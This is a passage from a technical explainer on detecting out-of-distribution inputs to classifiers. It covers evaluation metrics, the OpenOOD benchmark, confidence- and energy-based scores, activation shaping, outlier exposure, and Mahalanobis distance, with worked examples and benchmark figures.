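# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to machine-learning models, with and without differentiable methods

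## What counts as out-of-distribution, and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that are unlike its training data. For example, a classifier trained to label photographs as cats or dogs will give a photograph of an airplane one of those two labels, because it has no other outputs. It may even assign that label a high probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to point out that an airplane may happen to contain the features that separate cats from dogs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes such failures as silent. For instance, a medical classifier may return a confident diagnosis for a hard case that it should have referred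 to a doctor, and nobody learns that anything went wrong. A detector is added to the model to try to flag such cases.

### Which inputs count

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a distribution that puts its mass where the training distribution has almost none. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that even the field's founding papers did not formally define the term, and it provides a definition. A distribution is OOD if, for any share δ below 100%, some region of the space of inputs and labels contains more than δ of that distribution's probability but has zero probability under the training distribution. For example, pictures of cars, labeled as cars, are OOD relative to a dataset of animals.

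The definition describes whole distributions of inputs paired with labels, but a detector has to judge one input at a time, without its label. If cats are in-distribution and foxes are not, no detector can reliably classify a photograph too dark to show which of the two it contains. Whether in-distribution examples alone are enough to learn the boundary is a further, theoretical question.

Semantic shift is a change between training and test data in what the inputs show, such as a new class like the airplane. Covariate shift is a change in how the inputs look that leaves their correct labels the same, as when cartoons of dogs replace photographs of dogs. *COOkeD* (2025) defines semantic shift as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), with new classes among the labels, and covariate shift as P(X) ≠ P′(X), with the classes unchanged, where X is the input, Y is the label, P is the training distribution and P′ is the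 test distribution. The condition about new classes matters because a change in the proportion of cats to dogs also alters P(Y) but brings in nothing unfamiliar.

Researchers also sort OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is near-OOD and a page of handwriting is far-OOD. Definitions of near and far vary. *COOkeD* uses "near" for datasets with semantic shift alone and "far" for those where the appearance changes too, while *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the distance between the network's internal features. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand very diverse classes, Zhang and colleagues classed outlier sets as near if they were hard for existing detectors, so near-OOD inputs on ImageNet are harder to detect by definition.

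*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found an exception to this pattern in object detectors, which locate things in a scene as well as name them. Near-OOD objects were easier to detect than far-OOD ones. Some methods located about 20% of the unknown objects in the near sets, compared with around 5% in the far sets.

Several neighboring fields have similar aims. Anomaly detection looks for departures from a defined normal state. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains that it treats all normal data as one group, with no need to sort it into classes. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to identify known classes and reject unknown ones. This is nearly the same task as OOD detection, and *OpenOOD* (2022) attributes the difference entirely to how researchers build the tests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes misclassification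 detection as looking for wrong answers on ID inputs. It is easy to confuse with OOD detection because both produce a warning about the model's answer.

### From a network's output to a flag

Most detectors get their material from a classifier that already exists. A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, and the vector of activations just before the final layer is known as the features. The final layer turns the features into logits, one raw score for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

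p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(k) is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes j. Suppose a dog-or-cat classifier gives a photograph a logit of 4 for dog and 1 for cat. Softmax then gives dog a probability of 95%. Logits of 1 and −2 give the same result, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. The probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so none is assigned to "neither". A detector that uses only the probabilities therefore has less information than one that uses the logits or features of the same network.

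A detector computes a single number, the OOD score S(x), for each input x. It flags x if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a chosen threshold, and accepts it otherwise.

In theory, the best possible score is the likelihood ratio p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x), the density of the outliers at x divided by the density of the ID data there. At every false-alarm rate, this ratio catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) derive it in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about deciding between two hypotheses. Nobody can compute the ratio in deployment, because it requires the density of outliers that have yet to arrive. Practical detectors use other scores instead, and Li and colleagues argue that the ones taken from a classifier measure something other than whether an input is OOD. The ratio also doesn't depend on the classifier's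 mistakes, so a perfect OOD detector could accept every ID input that the classifier gets wrong.

Engineers choose the threshold separately, often using held-out ID data and no outliers. For instance, they may set it so that the detector accepts 95% of the held-out inputs. The resulting false-alarm rate holds only for the mix of classes in that held-out set. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that false alarms are more frequent for some classes than for others. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of cats and 8% of dogs, its false-alarm rate is 5% on an even mix of the two and 8% on dogs alone.

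### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector's score separates OOD inputs from ID inputs without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. For example, if three ID inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5, the OOD input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

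FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The name means the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but papers disagree on which class is positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. The OpenOOD benchmark counted ID inputs as positive in 2022 and switched to OOD inputs in v1.5. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without explanation.

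As Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score doesn't change AUROC, because every pairwise comparison stays the same. FPR95 can change substantially. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. AUROC is 81% under either convention, but FPR95 is 43% with ID as the positive class and 90% with OOD as the positive class. FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention.

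AUROC also has a weakness, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) describes imaginary detectors that all reach 100% AUROC but differ in the gap between ID and OOD scores. Almost any threshold in the middle works when the gap is wide, but a slightly misplaced threshold ruins detection when the gap is very narrow.

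They also measured how well a detector works when a single threshold must serve for every kind of outlier, as it must in real use. They tested ODIN, a detector built on softmax probabilities, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ID images, ODIN missed 4% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a set of everyday objects, and 51% of those from SVHN, a set of house numbers. The AUROC on SVHN was 90%, so it would be hard to tell from the AUROC alone that ODIN misses half of these outliers at that threshold.

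### When outliers are rare

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 10,000 inputs include 100 OOD inputs (1%) and 9,900 ID inputs. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of the ID inputs and catches 40% of the OOD inputs has an FPR95 of 60%, with ID as the positive class. It raises 495 false flags and 40 correct ones, so about 7% of its flags are right, and it misses 60 OOD inputs.

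Catching more outliers would not raise the share of correct flags very much. If the detector caught all 100 at the same false-alarm rate, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, half the flags would be correct if the detector still caught its 40 outliers, though raising the threshold to reach that rate would probably lose some of them. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 6%, the detector would produce 99 more false flags, more than twice its 40 correct flags.

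People tend to overlook this arithmetic, a mistake called the base rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), which is about finding damage in structures from images, discusses it. Benchmarks make the mistake easy to make because, in a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are real outliers, and it falls when outliers are rare. But AUPR reflects how rare outliers are in the test set, and the rate in deployment may be quite different or unknown. How much a precision of 7% matters depends on what a flag triggers. At that precision, there are about thirteen flagged inputs for each real outlier, which may be acceptable if a reviewer gives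 each one a quick second look, but hardly so if each flag makes a car hand control back to its driver.

### The OpenOOD protocol

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test set-ups of more than a hundred recent papers and found no consistent pairing of training data with outliers. Some researchers had also tuned their detectors on the outliers they used for the final test. The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol specifies the pairings for four benchmarks, all for image classification.

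| ID dataset | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Outliers for validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |
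| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. ImageNet-1K is the full thousand-class set, and ImageNet-200 is a subset for researchers with less computing power. In the CIFAR benchmarks, the near-OOD images show objects much like the ID ones, and the far-OOD images show digits, surface patterns and scenes. SSB-hard draws 980 further classes from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO is a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. The benchmark leaves out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images because their content overlaps with the CIFAR classes. It also excludes some once-popular outlier sets because detectors could recognize them by their resizing artifacts.

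Researchers may tune a detector's settings only on the validation outliers, whose classes do not appear among the test outliers. However, the validation images come from the same collections as one of the test sets, so the detector is still tuned on images similar in style to some of the test images. Methods that use outlier exposure, which trains the model to be uncertain on example outliers, get a separate set of training outliers that shares no classes with the test data. The first version of OpenOOD lacked this separation. When training and test outliers share classes, the task becomes ordinary supervised classification. ImageNet-1K has no such set, because outliers that do not overlap with the test data are hard to find.

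These standard tests concern semantic shift. The two ImageNet benchmarks also have a full-spectrum version, which adds covariate-shifted images to the ID side and counts flagging them as an error. The added images come from ImageNet-C (corrupted images), ImageNet-R (changes of style) and ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected sample of the same classes). On the full-spectrum version of ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten percentage points. This suggests that many of them respond substantially to unusual appearance, regardless of what the image shows.

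Whether that is a fault is debatable. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* counts a dog of a breed missing from the training set as OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as ID, because a human annotator would still call it a dog and because a system that withholds its answers on flagged inputs would lose correct ones. Their argument is strong when the classifier still classifies the shifted images correctly. In their own experiments, though, a standard network's accuracy dropped from 76% on ordinary ImageNet images to 54% once shifted ones were mixed in. Some of the flags on shifted images were therefore probably useful warnings, even though the benchmark counts them as false alarms.

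The protocol covers only image classifiers, and it omits detectors built on generative models, which had not worked at ImageNet's scale. Despite these limits, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same suites. Newer datasets are designed to grade outliers more finely. For example, *ICONIC-444* (2026), with 3.1 million images, adds "extreme" and synthetic groups to the near and far ones.

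### Gradients, and computations that lack them

A gradient is a list of slopes. It gives, for each of many adjustable quantities, how fast some output changes when that quantity changes a little. In training, the output is the cost J, a measure of the model's error, and the adjustable quantities are the model's parameters θ. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives the usual update for a single parameter:

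new θ = old θ − η · ∂J/∂θ

The slope ∂J/∂θ points toward greater error, so the update moves θ in the opposite direction, by a step whose size depends on the learning rate η. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in a neural network by applying the chain rule backward from the output layer. It can also compute slopes with respect to the input, which show how to change a picture to raise or lower a score.

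A computation is non-differentiable when it has no useful gradient. Its output may jump or stay flat as the input changes, or the computation may be hidden, as when a model runs on someone else's server and returns only a label. A decision tree has the first problem because it sorts inputs through a series of if-then tests. *GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) writes each test as a step function, equal to 1 when the tested feature reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The function's gradient is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else. In Marton's example, a bank's tree tests whether an applicant's balance is at least 10,354.5. Balances of 9,000 and 9,001 both lead to a refusal, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't show where the threshold lies or which way to move.

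Decision trees can be trained without gradients. CART, an algorithm from the 1980s that is still widely used, grows a tree one split at a time, choosing the split that best separates the classes at each node. However, the best split at one node may be a poor one for the tree as a whole.

A decision tree can also have a substitute gradient. A soft decision tree replaces the hard step at each split with a smooth S-shaped curve and sends each input down both branches with different probabilities. Marton and colleagues keep the hard step for predictions but use the slope of the smooth curve during training, a technique called the straight-through operator. Anyone who can inspect a tree, including an attacker, can therefore build a substitute gradient for it.

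A detection system can use gradients when training the underlying model, when computing the detector's score, and during correction, which is whatever the system does after flagging an input, such as abstaining, repairing the input or adapting the model. It can use them at one stage and not another. For example, gradient descent may have trained the network, but reading off its largest softmax probability takes a single forward pass and no gradient. The question is which parts of detection and correction need gradients.

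## Detectors that read the classifier's confidence

The simplest detectors compute an OOD score from the logits or softmax probabilities that a classifier produces in an ordinary forward pass. The scores in this section need no gradients at detection time, whereas two related detectors, ODIN and GradNorm, use backpropagation.

### Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability a classifier gives its predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline detector that flags an input when its MSP is low. This assumes that a classifier spreads its probability over more classes when an input is unfamiliar. They warned that the MSP is misleading on its own, because networks also give high probabilities to OOD inputs and to wrong answers. But the detector can work without accurate probabilities, as long as OOD inputs usually get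 a lower MSP than ID inputs.

Two other scores skip the softmax step. The maximum logit is the largest raw class score, and a low value is suspicious. The energy combines all the logits, and a high value is suspicious:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z(k))

Here z(k) is the logit of class k. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is usually close to the negative of the maximum logit. The table gives the scores for three inputs to a three-class classifier.

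| Score | Logits (6, 1, 0) | Logits (2, −3, −4) | Logits (6, 6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.499 |
| Maximum logit | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Energy | −6.0 | −2.0 | −6.7 |
| Average gap between the top logit and the rest | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

Every logit of the second input is 4 lower than the corresponding logit of the first. Softmax ignores such a shift, so MSP is the same for both, while the maximum logit and the energy differ by 4. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, express the relation between the three scores as an identity:

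log MSP = E(x) + max z(k)

The log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the sum of the energy and the maximum logit. ID inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit than OOD inputs, so adding the two cancels much of the difference that a detector could use. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives an example in which a network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned MSPs of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a house number from SVHN, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

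Liu and colleagues attribute the lower energy of ID inputs to training. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. Once the correct class has the highest probability, the rise outweighs the falls, and the energy of that training example drops. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the loss unchanged but lowers the energy by 10. Ordinary training therefore doesn't fix the level of the energy for familiar or unfamiliar inputs. For this reason, Liu and colleagues' description of the energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs is too strong for an ordinary classifier.

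Energy often works better than MSP. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with energy reduced the average FPR95 over six outlier sets from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose by only one percentage point, to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the sets, SVHN and Textures.

The third input in the table shows another problem with MSP. It could be an ID photograph of a dog that might be either of two similar breeds. Its MSP is only 0.499, so it looks suspicious even though the classifier has strong evidence for both breeds. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argued in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that this happens often when a dataset has many similar classes, and proposed using the maximum logit instead. This raised AUROC by only 0.14 percentage points on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite distinct, but raised average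 AUROC from 76% to 86% on Places365, which has 365 classes of scenes.

Much of the gain on Places365 came from computer-generated blobs, for which AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. AUROC rose only from 61% to 64% for photographs of 69 unseen kinds of scene. The maximum logit has a clearer advantage when a picture can have several correct labels, because the probabilities need not add up to one. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to such a classifier, AUROC fell by 19.6%.

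A newer score, LogitGap, uses the average gap between the top logit and the others. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) justifies it by observing that OOD inputs tend to have flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values elsewhere. Like MSP, the gap doesn't change when all the logits shift by the same amount, so it can't separate the first two inputs in the table. That may matter little in practice, because the paper found that ID and OOD inputs often have similar mean logits.

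### Confidence far from the training data

Many neural networks become more confident in their classifications as inputs move away from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built on the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

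Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive for a given input. Within a region of input space where the same units are active, the network is linear, with each logit equal to a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. There are finitely many such regions, and multiplying an input by an ever larger number α eventually moves it into one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others widens without limit.

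Suppose the logits of two classes are 2α and α. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a fixed constant before the softmax, only delays this rise. Using energy instead doesn't help if the leading logit is rising, because the energy then falls and the input looks increasingly familiar.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which is a very mild condition. A more important limit is that the result doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values lie in a fixed range and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. It is more relevant to inputs without natural bounds, such as some physical measurements. The theorem also doesn't cover every classifier. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs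 depend on the distance to stored training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

### Reshaping the features: ReAct and ASH

Activation shaping changes the features before the final layer turns them into logits. The detector then usually computes the energy from the new logits.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, examined the features of a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on ImageNet. ID images produced fairly even average activations across the features. OOD images produced much more uneven ones, with a few very high values, and these could push up a logit and make the input look familiar. ReAct therefore cuts every activation above a limit c down to c:

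new h = min(h, c)

Here h is one activation. Sun and colleagues set c so that 90% of ID activations fall below it. Suppose a logit is the sum of ten activations and c is 1. An ID input with ten activations of 0.9 has a logit of 9.0. An OOD input with eight activations of 0.3 and two of 4 has a logit of 10.4, so it looks more familiar than the ID input. Clipping leaves the ID logit at 9.0 but lowers the OOD logit to 4.4.

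On ImageNet, ReAct reduced the average FPR95 of the energy score over four outlier sets from 58% to 31%. Using the clipped features for classification as well lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by classifying with the original features. Sun and colleagues clipped at the 90th percentile, which they chose using images of random noise rather than the test outliers. Clipping at the 65th percentile raised FPR95 to 75%, which is worse than without clipping.

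ASH does almost the reverse, removing low activations and keeping high ones. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) tested three versions. ASH-P sets most of an input's activations to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ASH-B also replaces the surviving activations with one shared value. ASH-S multiplies the survivors by exp(s1/s2), where s1 is the sum of the activations before the removal and s2 is the sum afterwards. None of the three needs statistics from the training data.

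On the same network and outlier sets, FPR95 was 50% with ASH-P and 23% with each of the other two. Most of the improvement therefore comes from changing the surviving activations. The formula for ASH-S suggests why. Suppose two inputs each have activations that add up to 10, and the survivors add up to 4 for the first and 8 for the second. ASH-S multiplies the first input's survivors by about 12 and the second's by about 3.5. Their new sums are about 49 and 28, so the input with more concentrated activations ends up with the weaker signal. If OOD inputs have a few very high activations, as Sun and colleagues found, ASH-S weakens their signal relative to other inputs', as clipping does.

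### Results on OpenOOD

The original papers used different networks and outlier sets, so their figures are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues tested all five detectors under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. The table gives their 2023 AUROC figures for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
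|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

On ImageNet-1K, activation shaping (ASH) improved far-OOD detection considerably but near-OOD detection by only about two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, MSP was the best of the five detectors on near-OOD inputs, and ASH was by far the worst.

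ASH's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is far lower than in the original paper, where Djurisic and colleagues reported 96.6% for ASH-S and 94.6% for the energy score. They used a different network and included resized outlier sets of a kind that OpenOOD excludes. Easier outliers can explain only part of the gap, because the energy score fell by just three to seven points between the two tests, while ASH fell by about twenty. ASH's performance probably depends on how the network's activations are distributed. Zhang and colleagues also found that ReAct and ASH performed much worse on transformers, a newer type of network, than on the ResNet-50.

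Better training can improve detection as much as a better score can. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each image. It raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest in the benchmark, but raised MSP's by only 1.5 points.

*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same CIFAR-10 values for MSP and energy as reference figures. Its own improvement comes from training with outliers.

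### Uncertainty about the label and about the input

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't solve the underlying problem, because a classifier's confidence reflects what they call label uncertainty, or doubt about which known class an input belongs to. A detector has to measure OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. An ID input can have high label uncertainty because it is ambiguous, while an OOD input can have low label uncertainty because it strongly resembles a known class.

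A test of the first case used ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given several labels. These images are in-distribution, but low confidence in any single label is reasonable. The outliers came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs whose classes don't overlap with the thousand ImageNet classes. Confidence-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The maximum logit and the energy, which were meant to tolerate ambiguous images, didn't remove the problem.

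Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as for real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about pictures of striped patterns as about in-distribution images, so detection based on confidence was close to chance.

They then measured FPR95 for 14 models on three outlier sets, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. The average was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for the maximum logit, the energy and the entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread). Larger models and broader training lowered the rate. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of MSP was 83% for a small ResNet-18 and 56% for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, which means the larger model still missed more than half of the outliers.

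Their language test used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. On SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, FPR95 was 95% to 96% for all four scores. A detector that flagged inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would also accept 95% of OOD inputs. On QNLI, which is adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, FPR95 was 83% to 88%.

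The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it appears, because SNLI uses the same three labels on different material. That makes it closer to a covariate shift than to a new class. BART may well have classified many of the inputs correctly, and a user might not want those flagged. The poor result on QNLI is more worrying because QNLI is a different task.

Li and colleagues make a convincing case that confidence can't guarantee detection, but it can still help. At an FPR95 of 66.5%, a detector catches about a third of the outliers, while random flagging would catch only 5%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) had defended such detectors on similar grounds in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, as heuristics that work without a model of the full data distribution. Such a heuristic may be worth having as a quick first check, especially against far-OOD inputs, but not as the only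 safeguard where missing an outlier has serious consequences.

### Outlier exposure

If ordinary training gives a classifier no reason to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, an obvious remedy is to supply one. Outlier exposure trains the model on its usual labeled data and on a separate set of outliers, for which the target is an equal probability for every class. The loss has two parts:

L = −log p(y | x) − λ · (1/K) Σ log p(k | x′)

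Here x is an ID input with correct label y, x′ is an outlier, and the sum runs over the K classes. The weight λ controls how much the outliers count, and Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images. With three classes, the outlier term before weighting is about 3.5 if the model gives an outlier probabilities of 99%, 0.5% and 0.5%. It falls to its minimum of 1.1 if all three probabilities are equal. Gradient descent on this loss changes the network, but the detector can still use plain MSP afterwards.

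In the original experiments, outlier exposure raised average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 97.8%. For a film-review classifier, it raised AUROC from 61.6% to 89.3%. It also improved detection of kinds of outlier that were absent from training. For instance, a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs became better at detecting emojis.

Under the stricter OpenOOD protocol, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 94.8%, from 88.0% with MSP alone. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the method helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC by eight points but far-OOD AUROC by less than four. Several methods that used no outliers did better on the far sets. Li and colleagues found no improvement on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look very different from the photographs used as training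 outliers.

The choice of outliers therefore matters a lot. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers. Hein and colleagues had more success with noise by searching around each noise image for the variant that made the network most confident, then training on that variant. This reduced the network's confidence on unrelated images as well as on noise, but the search uses gradients.

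Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate at its main task. The loss is usually small on ordinary test images, such as a fall from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD. It can be larger under covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images look different. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without, and tested both on corrupted images and on images of the same classes from other collections. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% across these tests. They attribute this to training the model to be uncertain over a very wide range of inputs, which can include unusual pictures of familiar things. For a system that must keep working in fog or with a new camera, this loss could outweigh the gain in detection.

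In one variant of outlier exposure, Liu and colleagues add a training penalty when the energy of an ID input is above one limit or the energy of an outlier is below another. The penalty sets the level of the energy, which ordinary training leaves unconstrained. On their CIFAR-10 tests, the average FPR95 was 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for standard outlier exposure.

The other variant, AOE, drops the equal probabilities. Wan and colleagues point out that a school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, and that a uniform target trains the model to ignore this. AOE instead divides the model's logits for an outlier by a temperature learned during training, and uses the resulting softer probabilities as the target. If the logits for the school bus are 0 for cat, 0 for dog and 4 for truck, the model's probability for truck is 96%. With a temperature of 4, the target for truck is 58%, which is much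 less confident but still favors truck.

### Adding an "unseen" class

A more direct approach is to give the classifier an extra output for everything outside the K known classes. Training uses the ordinary classification loss, with every outlier labeled as class K + 1:

L = −log p(y | x) − λ · log p(K + 1 | x′)

The probability of the extra class can then serve as the OOD score. This addresses Li and colleagues' main objection, because the model can now assign an input to none of the known classes. However, it has to learn the extra class from examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network detected bottles and cans as OOD, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

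That experiment was a hard test because training included only two kinds of outlier. OCL, which also adds an outlier class, does much better with hundreds of kinds. Wan and colleagues compared OCL with outlier exposure and AOE on OpenOOD v1.5. The table's columns give near-OOD AUROC, far-OOD AUROC and accuracy on ID images, in that order.

| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet-200 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
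|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 88.0% / 90.7% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 95.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% / 96.0% | 84.5% / 88.2% | 94.6% |
| Extra class (OCL) | 94.8% / 96.7% | 84.2% / 89.8% | 93.8% |
| AOE | 95.6% / 97.0% | 85.6% / 89.2% | 94.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the extra-class method detected outliers about as well as outlier exposure but lowered accuracy somewhat more. All three methods that trained on outliers clearly beat MSP there. On ImageNet-200, they improved near-OOD detection by only one or two points, and none matched MSP on far-OOD inputs, even though they had trained on images from 800 additional classes.

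## Detectors that measure distance between features

A distance-based detector flags an input if its features are too far from those of the training data. The distance can be large for every known class, whereas softmax probabilities show only how the known classes compare with one another. The difficulty is deciding which differences between features should count towards the distance.

### The Mahalanobis score

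Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of the bell curve. Each class c has its own mean μ(c), which is the average feature vector of its training inputs. All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together:

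Σ = average of (z − μ(y))(z − μ(y))ᵀ over all training inputs

Here z is an input's feature vector and y is its class. The log density of class c at z is then:

log p(z | c) = −½ (z − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ(c)) + constant

The constant depends only on Σ and the number of features, so it is the same for every class and every input. Dropping it along with the factor of −½, and keeping only the closest class, gives the OOD score:

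S(x) = min over c of (z − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ(c))

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. It measures how far an input lies from the class mean relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose a class is centered at (0, 0) and has two uncorrelated features, the first with a variance of 9 and the second with a variance of 1.

| Point | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
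|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 0) | 4 | 4²/9 + 0²/1 = 1.8 |
| B = (0, 3) | 3 | 0²/9 + 3²/1 = 9.0 |

Point A is more suspicious by Euclidean distance and point B by Mahalanobis distance. A is only 1.3 standard deviations from the mean, because the first feature varies widely, while B is 3 standard deviations away.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its connection to softmax. When Bayes' rule turns the Gaussian densities into class probabilities, the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z cancels because it is the same for every class. This leaves a linear function of z for each class, which is the form of a network's final layer. Gaussian features with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features, because it can also work well on features that aren't Gaussian. Stronger support comes from experiments in which assigning each input to the class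 with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own softmax output.

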